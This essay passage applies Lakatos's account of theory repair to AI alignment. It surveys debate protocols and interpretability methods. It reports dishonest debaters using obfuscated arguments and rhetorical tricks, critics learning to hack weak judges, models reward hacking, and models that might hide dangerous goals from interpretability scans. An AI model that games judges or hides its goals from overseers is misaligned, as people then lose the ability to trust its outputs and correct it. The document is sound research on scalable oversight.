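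Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos was revising, wanted scientists to say in advance what result would make them abandon a theory. Lakatos thought this too strict, because even the best theories have known failures from the start. Newton's theory couldn't properly explain the moon's motion when he published it. Newton also worked through a series of models that he knew were false. He began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun, then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them all a size, and finally let the planets pull on one another. He could foresee most of the failures and planned how to deal with them.

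Lakatos called a repair theoretically progressive if the new version of the theory predicts something unexpected that the old one didn't, and empirically progressive if some of the new predictions come true. He called a programme progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. He required only that predictions be confirmed now and then, not that every repair succeed immediately.

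Suppose a safety method fails on one AI model, and its developers blame a fault in that model's training data. If they are right, the method should work once they retrain the model without the faulty data, which is a new prediction they can test. If they instead say that the method was never meant for models of that kind, they have removed the obstacle without predicting anything new.

### Neptune and Vulcan

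Astronomers twice tried to save Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that Newton was right and worked out where another planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched the position Le Verrier had sent to the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within about one degree of it.

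Neptune's discovery within one degree of the position Le Verrier predicted was strong evidence for his calculation. If the planet could have been anywhere along the zodiac, the chance of coming that close by luck was about one in 180. Even if a correct theory gave him only a 50% chance of coming that close, the discovery favoured his calculation over luck by a factor of 90. For a search that found no obstacles to an alignment approach to be equally strong evidence that none exist, it would need about a 99% chance of detecting an obstacle if there were one.

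In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun was moving forward by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed an unseen cause, this time a planet or a group of smaller bodies close to the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, said he had seen a dark spot cross the sun that spring, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. For decades astronomers looked for it during eclipses and on dates when it should have crossed the sun. A few reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting, and by 1908 eclipse photographs had all but ruled out a planet large enough to explain Mercury's motion.

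Other repairs also failed. One slightly changed the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law, which fitted Mercury's orbit but gave the wrong answer for the moon's. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, correctly predicted Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that this success was a problem for Lakatos's original standard because Mercury's motion wasn't a new fact. Astronomers had known about it for more than half a century. Lakatos accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as new if nobody designed the theory to explain it. Under this rule, Einstein's theory gets credit for Mercury but the altered exponent does not.

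Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was about as reasonable as his proposal of Neptune had been. Both kept Newton's laws and predicted a planet that astronomers could look for, and by 1859 the method had already worked once. Only the searches showed that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. Likewise, if an alignment team has successfully explained past failures without abandoning its approach, that is some reason to take its next explanation seriously, but the explanation still needs to be tested.

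Neptune was also easier to look for than Vulcan. It was visible in a good telescope on any clear night, while the sun's glare would have hidden Vulcan most of the time, so each failed search for Vulcan was weak evidence against it. A swarm of small bodies would have been even harder to see. Researchers who respond to failed tests by proposing causes that are harder and harder to detect may be right, but surviving those tests gives their approach little support.

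### When to give up

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme, because one that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Without a time limit, he argued, the standard has no practical force and is just a "verbal ornament". But any limit would be arbitrary, since anyone allowed to wait ten years can ask why not eleven.

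One of Lakatos's examples shows how long a recovery can take. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, however, repeatedly measured at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods, with some success. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, who had made very precise measurements, gave up and called the idea baseless. Early in the twentieth century, physicists and chemists discovered that an element can be a mixture of isotopes, atoms that differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Ordinary chlorine mixes atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's followers had been right to suspect a mixture, but their chemical methods could not have separated it.

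Calling a recent programme "degenerating" can also be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1974 Peter Urbach, a follower of Lakatos, used the label for attempts to explain differences in IQ scores between groups by their environments. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores in 14 countries had risen greatly from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain.

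Lakatos replied that he was judging programmes, not telling scientists what to work on. People may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it has done. He thought it rational to take a risk and irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk". But he also wrote that journals should generally reject such people's papers and that foundations should refuse them money. These penalties give his standard some practical effect, but they could also stop a programme that would later succeed, as Prout's did. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Feyerabend's objection as still unanswered.

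Feyerabend's objection matters less for a developer deciding whether to depend on an alignment approach. The developer can judge the approach on its record so far, without predicting whether it might recover in 20 years, and can reconsider if it does. Funders do have to decide when to stop funding an approach, but they can compare it with other uses of the money instead of setting a deadline.

### Working on an approach and relying on it

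Another philosopher of science, Larry Laudan, made a similar distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), judging research traditions by the problems they solve. A tradition's score is the number of empirical problems it has solved, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it faces, such as contradictions. Solving an old problem counts even if the solution leads to no new prediction.

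Laudan thought scientists should accept the tradition with the highest score but could reasonably pursue whichever one was improving fastest. Suppose an old tradition has had a score of 30 for ten years, while a new one has risen from 2 to 8 in the past year. Scientists should go on accepting the old one, but they have good reason to work on the new one. This is why it could make sense to work on Galileo's physics when Aristotle's still explained more.

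The scores are hard to calculate, since there is no agreed way to count or weigh problems, and someone could turn one solved problem into ten by describing it in more detail. Laudan also counted an unsolved problem as an anomaly only if a rival had solved it. That rule suits a choice between scientific theories, but under it an obstacle that no known alignment approach can overcome would count against none of them. Developers also need more than a ranking, because the best available approach may still be too weak to rely on.

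The distinction between pursuing an approach and accepting it is still useful. If finding no obstacles raises an approach's chance of scaling from 30% to 46%, that is an excellent reason to fund more work on it but a poor reason to deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe if the approach failed.

### Adding conditions until no attack counts

Lakatos first studied this kind of repair in mathematics. Leonhard Euler had noticed that if you take the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, subtract the edges and add the faces, you get 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians could save the rule by limiting it to solids without hollows, then add another condition for the next counterexample. In the extreme case, the rule would be true by definition because it would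 apply only to solids that give 2.

Daniel Bernstein, who counted the broken post-quantum systems, sees something similar in the defence of ML-KEM, the lattice-based encryption standard. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, was debating whether to endorse ML-KEM on its own for web connections. The alternative was to combine it with elliptic-curve cryptography, so that an attacker would have to break both. One supporter of using ML-KEM alone argued that, at the sizes the standard uses, no known attack exploits the structure of its lattices to do better than general lattice attacks.

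Bernstein responded the next day in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog. He argued that each condition in this claim leaves out known attacks.

| Condition in the claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Only "cryptanalysis" counts | Attacks on software, including timing attacks that forced three rounds of emergency repairs to ML-KEM's reference program |
| The attack must exploit the lattice's "module" structure | Attacks on gaps in security proofs, such as one that disproved a claim about the related system FrodoKEM |
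| The lattice must have at least two components | A fast quantum attack on a well-known 2009 system that used lattices with one component |
| The attack must beat general lattice attacks | Improvements to the general attacks themselves, including two reported in late 2025 |

Bernstein calls it "content-free" to say that no attacks of a certain kind are known if people defined that kind to exclude every known attack. He adds that the claim was false even with all its conditions. A February 2026 paper reported using the structure of ML-KEM's lattices to save a few bits, and each bit saved halves the computation an attack needs.

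The other side has a reasonable technical case. ML-KEM uses lattices with two to four components, so an attack that works only on lattices with one component doesn't break it. Timing flaws occur in particular programs, and developers can fix those without changing the standard. Designers can allow for known general attacks when they choose the size of the lattices. An improved attack that saves a few bits also makes little practical difference by itself. If an attack needed 2¹⁴⁰ operations, saving four bits would leave 2¹³⁶, still far beyond any real attacker.

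Small improvements to attacks can add up, though. Bernstein's example is a 2010 proposal to use lattices of dimension 256, which its designers thought would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many later papers each reduced the number of operations a little, and he says the true figure is now far below 2¹⁵⁰. FrodoKEM, which developed from this proposal, uses much larger lattices.

ML-KEM's supporter also gave a positive reason for confidence, a proof that anyone who could solve typical cases of the underlying problem could also solve the hardest cases of a related lattice problem. The supporter admitted that the proof was asymptotic (it applies only once the lattices are large enough), but said that elliptic curves and RSA had nothing like it. Bernstein replied that even for a simpler kind of lattice, the best complete proof needs a dimension well above 10,000, while ML-KEM's largest is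 1,024. He also correctly pointed out that elliptic curves do have such a proof. You can turn a hard case into a typical one by adding a random number to the secret, then solve the typical case and subtract the number from the answer.

Whether a condition is an excuse depends partly on when people introduced it and what they predicted. Kyber's designers chose lattices with several components in 2017, after attacks on single-component lattices had improved. By Lakatos's standard this was a respectable repair, because it implied that those attacks would not extend to more components. Anthropic's quantum algorithm has since weakened that prediction, because it also works on some lattices with several components. But it is far too slow to break ML-KEM, the standardized version of Kyber, so the prediction has held up much better for the sizes in actual use than as a general rule.

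Someone deciding whether to use ML-KEM needs to consider faulty software as well as cryptanalysis, because an attacker could steal a key through either. Bernstein therefore recommended keeping elliptic curves as a second layer. In December, the reports about elliptic curves suggested that this layer might be the weaker one. That doesn't defeat his argument, since an attacker would still have to break both layers.

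### Three questions about repairs

A repair is stronger evidence for an approach if it predicts something new and the prediction comes true. It helps if researchers write down the prediction before they test it and report the result either way. If they have made five repairs and confirmed a new prediction from four of them, they have shown that they understand something about why their approach works. An approach with that history may deserve more trust than one that has never met an obstacle, since the second may just have faced easier tests.

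One consideration is whether the researchers kept their original goal. Lakatos criticized the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for losing sight of his. Carnap set out to show how far evidence can support scientific theories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The work looked productive because he had solved many problems along the way, but many of those problems arose only from his own earlier attempts. Lakatos had no objection to a change of goal if the new problem was more interesting than the old one. If an alignment team set out to oversee systems far more capable than people, and now claims only to oversee systems about as capable as people, its new method may still be valuable. But the absence of known obstacles to that method is not evidence that the team can achieve its original goal.

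An approach may have no known obstacles left because researchers dealt with each one by adding an assumption, but it can still fail if those assumptions are false. When an approach works only if all its assumptions are true, each new one makes success less likely unless it follows from the others. If five independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 59%. With ten, it is 35%. Testing the assumptions can reduce this risk, so it matters how many of the added ones anyone has checked.

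## Obstacles found in debate since 2018

Three OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, and people have been finding obstacles and changing its rules ever since. Researchers who had helped develop the approach found some of the most serious obstacles.

### The original protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two AI debaters. Both see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, developers can ask the system for its answer without holding a debate.

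Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument, rather than listing every consideration, until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won. If both sides play well, one path through the possible arguments is evidence about all the others.

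Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) treats this as an empirical question and reports a first test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater, who could both see the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest one won 74.4% of the time.

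### What the complexity theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues' main theoretical result replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. With a single debater, H can settle questions whose answers have a proof that is easy to check. With two, Alice wins a short debate about question q if she can make a statement x to which Bob has no successful reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Longer debates add more statements to the formula, alternating between Alice and Bob. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The shorthand for the result is DEBATE = PSPACE.

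Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and testing one number.

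Bob has to know in every round which half contains the lie. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues presented the result only as an analogy and listed reasons why debate might fail in practice. Judges may believe what they want to hear or be unable to follow the arguments, training may never get close to perfect play, and a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other can't refute.

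### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems that were hard for the judges. The dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Each side states a set of claims, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round |
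| Make only true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right, and win 98% of the time | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

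These changes didn't stop a tactic that Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater builds a long argument that must contain a mistake somewhere, but neither side knows where.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he guesses, and Alice divides the range he chose into ten more. After three rounds, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the range they are looking at contains a factor.

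A similar trick works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A whose truth nobody can determine, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, the conditional is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of her two assertions is false. She can split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

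An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one to the judge. When Bob offers a proof that his primality test works, Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. In both cases, one side says a long argument is probably sound, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Bob might persuade the judge that his proof is simple enough for Alice to have found any mistake in it, while nobody could expect him to find the factor. He would be arguing that the detection probability is high for his argument and low for hers. Barnes and Christiano thought this reply might work for primes, but they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they saw no general way to tell these from honest ones. An expert may sense that an approach to a problem is wrong without being able to justify this to a layperson.

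Debate researchers concluded that their earlier hopes had been too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would probably find any flaw. Such an argument is either short or has a conclusion that holds unless many of its steps are wrong. This reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full.

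### Two repairs from complexity theory

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the debater with the correct answer can always expect the higher score, even with limited computing time.

The drawback is that debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person can check. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. For instance, if the number of steps has to be squared to make the argument checkable by people, a million steps become a trillion.

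Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, avoids writing everything out. The current version is Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice gives a yes-or-no answer to the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
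2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for getting it wrong.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are higher.
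6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates in the comparison.

In the 600-digit example, Bob is sure that the number isn't prime, so he says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This agrees with his first estimate, since the ten claims can't all be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she always says that Bob's 90% is too low, she will gain 10 points nine times out of ten and lose 90 points the other time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has neutralized her argument without finding the mistake in it.

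But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a correct argument. Suppose Alice has a sound argument that needs all ten of its steps. Bob says one step is wrong and gives each a 90% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on any one step, so Alice can show only a small error in each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For the ten-step argument, ρ is 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most did has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. With d rounds after the opening estimates, an honest Alice can expect a score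 of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, so unstable arguments give a much weaker training signal.

Without stability, the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe. Bob can still defeat a false argument, but he can also defeat a true one that depends on every detail. Mathematical proofs are often like this, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could have computers check the mathematical parts and use debate for the rest.

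The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody can run that procedure. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous answer to a rare question.

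An earlier preprint also defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. Researchers therefore still have reason to look for obstacles even after someone publishes a proof that one is gone.

### Proofs without an honest opponent

Debate also relies on one of the two AI systems arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to do without this assumption, because training may not give either system a reason to be truthful. They use interactive proofs, in which a single untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier.

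Computer scientists have had powerful interactive proofs for decades, but those apply to computations that people can specify completely. In alignment, some steps query a human or a database, which the verifier can consult but can't look inside. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on a million human judgements and one wrong judgement would change it, the verifier has to check them all.

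Chen and colleagues therefore limit one version of their method to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. If more than 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, a prover who wants to fake it has to falsify that many, and 300 random checks will catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. This is the rule of three again, but here the detection probability comes from the structure of the computation rather than from a guess. The prover also has to commit to a summary of all the answers before learning which ones the verifier will check.

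Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the work needed for such proofs by saving and restoring an AI system's state. The verifier asks one question, rewinds the system and asks another, so the system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. They tested the method on computations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times. The verifier needed about 76 checks, and a cheating prover had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding. For this level of protection with so few checks, the computation would have to tolerate roughly 30% wrong answers. The method also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

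Both papers restrict the problem as Barnes and Christiano's analysis suggested, to arguments that become invalid only if they contain many mistakes. Both also need an explicit description of the computation, which people don't have for what a neural network has learned from its training data.

### Experiments with judges

In several earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were weaker when no information was hidden from the judge.

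Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who already had opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The five experiments had 507 participants. Reading a debate raised the share of people who picked the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might argue for either statement, made no significant difference.

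Guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is an improvement but still a poor basis for a training signal. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. AI judges started out more accurate and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) examined how easily debaters can manipulate people. Each of 369 participants read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single trick had a statistically significant effect.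 Liu and colleagues tested only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a random sample of tricks might have a smaller effect. But training also reinforces whatever persuades the judge, and an honest debater would have to use the same tricks to keep up.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, another copy of it criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. It made no difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge did less of its own checking when given a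 criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule about when debate helps. More capable critics should have a bigger advantage over the judge, but their criticisms may also be harder to check.

### Training against a weaker judge

Debate is meant to be a training method, but researchers have only recently used it to train capable models. In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), Wells and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a smaller model as judge. The solutions improved, and with the weak judge they became more accurate than when the model trained without a critic. But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In longer debates,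 the critic agreed that a solution was right, then attacked it in the final statement, when it was too late to reply. The published curves come from a single training run per setting, but the researchers expect the same problem with other models because the rules reward the critic only for getting solutions rejected.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had better results with larger models and harder problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. As a baseline, they trained a model to satisfy a weaker AI judge without a critic. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy held up as training continued, and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The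 stability matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point.

The result depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also point out that the limit can prevent the critic from explaining a real mistake clearly. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, which describes a way to imitate training with less compute, likewise found that more rounds made the judge harder to exploit. In that setup, training the critic as well as the solver had no measurable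 added benefit.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. The models didn't become more truthful, and settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or made the debate uninformative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and say that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. Their experiments can't rule out that it does, because they used models with only a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. They also trained the estimator on labels from a stronger AI model, which the original protocol doesn't provide.

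### Which searches found which obstacles

Theorists had warned before 2020 that perfect play might take too much computation, but only human debates showed that a dishonest debater could exploit this on ordinary questions. Through theory alone, researchers found the error in the stability definition and showed that not every computation has an efficient proof. Irving and colleagues expected biased judges and unstable training from the start, but did not know how large those problems would be. Only training runs revealed that the critic tended to condemn everything and drifted towards longer attacks.

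Each new kind of search found obstacles soon after people began using it. If people had stopped searching in 2019 and cited the lack of known fatal flaws, they would have been relying on a search that could not detect a large share of the possible obstacles. The training experiments could also miss obstacles, because their debaters were only moderately more capable than the judges. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two thirds of the problems without help.

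Some of the repairs led to new predictions that came true. If an opponent's objections protect the judge, adding a critic should reduce reward hacking and adding a round should help a weaker judge, and both happened. These successes support debate with a critic and short statements on problems that have a definite answer. They don't yet support the repairs for obfuscated arguments, which failed their only test in training.

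The goal has also narrowed. In 2018 the hope was that debate could settle any question in PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano later extended this to an even larger class. The current guarantees, as the researchers acknowledge, cover only stable arguments, robust computations or arguments that debaters can write out in full. These cases may include many of the questions that matter, but an absence of known obstacles would now be evidence only about them.

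Most of the added assumptions have not been checked. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system trained by debate is safe. According to Elasky and colleagues, it assumes that debate gives a trustworthy reward signal, that training converges and explores enough strategies, and that obfuscated arguments can be overcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who include Irving, write that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". They mention systematic errors in human judgement and the possibility that debaters may hide information in their subclaims. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives encouraging evidence about the reward signal, but only for mathematics problems and an AI judge. Researchers still don't know which real questions have stable arguments.

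## Obstacles found in interpretability

Interpretability researchers can see every number a model computes, including any that reveal what its output hides, whereas the judge in a debate sees only what the debaters write. But the researchers have to work out what those numbers mean.

Developers would most like to learn from interpretability that a model has no dangerous goal and isn't secretly reasoning about how to deceive people. One clear case of either would disprove this, but to conclude it they have to rely on having looked and found nothing.

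Interpretability therefore involves two inferences from absence. One is about the method, based on nobody having found a reason its tools must fail on more capable models. The other is about a particular model, based on researchers having used the tools on it and found nothing dangerous, a result we can call a clean scan.

Suppose people give a model a 70% chance of having no dangerous goal, and a tool finds such goals 90% of the time when it works on that kind of model. If the tool works, a scan that finds nothing raises the 70% to 96%. If the tool has only a 50% chance of working, and finds nothing when it doesn't work, it has a 45% chance of detecting a dangerous goal, and a clean scan raises the 70% to only 81%. A clean scan is even weaker evidence if the tool is more likely to fail on dangerous models, for example because they have learned to hide their goals.

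### Saliency maps and the dead salmon

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most in a network's classification of it. For a photograph of a bird, many of these maps traced the bird, so they seemed correct.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues checked whether saliency maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains the network's decisions should change completely, because a network with random weights no longer recognizes anything. Some maps changed, including the simplest kind, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, mostly showed the edges in the picture and barely changed when the higher layers were random.

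People had trusted these maps because they looked sensible, but a map of an image's edges would look sensible whatever the network had learned. Checking whether the maps looked sensible therefore had a close to zero probability of detecting a flaw in the method.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists several interpretability methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares these results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found apparent responses in the salmon's brain. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

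### More concepts than neurons

The units of a neural network are called neurons, and each one outputs a single number, its activation. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Some seemed to, but a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that seem to represent several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic.

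The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. The two activations are coordinates on a plane, and each concept has a direction 120° from the other two. If one concept is present with strength 1, the detectors for the other two each read cos 120° = −0.5, and the network can ignore negative readings. If two concepts are present with strength 1, their detectors each read 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of the correct 1. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely appear together.

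A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons that hardly interfere with one another. If networks represent concepts as such directions, a person could study every neuron separately and never find a dangerous concept spread across hundreds of them. This way of representing concepts, called superposition, became the main known obstacle to interpretability.

The main answer was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, h, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs x from h. In a common version, training minimizes

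‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but a worse reconstruction. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name the concept it stands for.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model. The results were good enough that the team felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The following year, Anthropic tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and acknowledged that it had still been an open question whether the method would work on large models.

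### What scaling up did and didn't test

The method produced readable features in the larger model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Researchers had since made so much progress on it that he listed the next five hurdles.

Olah also described a limit of the method. An autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. There must be at least a hundred such places in each neighbourhood, so Olah inferred that the model had at least 100 times as many features as the autoencoder had found. He compared the missing features to dark matter, and thought it might be impossible to detect features below some level of rarity.

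The features that the autoencoder misses could include dangerous ones. If it finds 1% of a model's features, and a dangerous feature is equally likely to be any of them, then checking every feature it found and seeing nothing dangerous would raise the probability that the model is safe only from 90% to 90.1%. Olah expected rare features to matter less because the model seldom uses them. That is reasonable for features that represent coffee shops, but a feature that represents a plan the model acts on only in unusual circumstances could also be rare.

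Autoencoders also leave out part of what the model computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a good autoencoder's reconstruction typically makes it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing activations at several layers could make it worse still. He argued that published papers had made the loss look small because they reported it on a scale that hides how hard the last bit of accuracy is to gain. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't settle which features are the true ones, since different sets of features can fit equally well.

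Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team recalled learning little in the first six months about whether the method could make any activation readable. Researchers found no failures when they moved to the largest models, and new designs reduced the reconstruction error. But nobody could say how small the error had to be, so hardly any result would have counted as an obstacle to scaling. That is part of the reason the method had no known obstacles.

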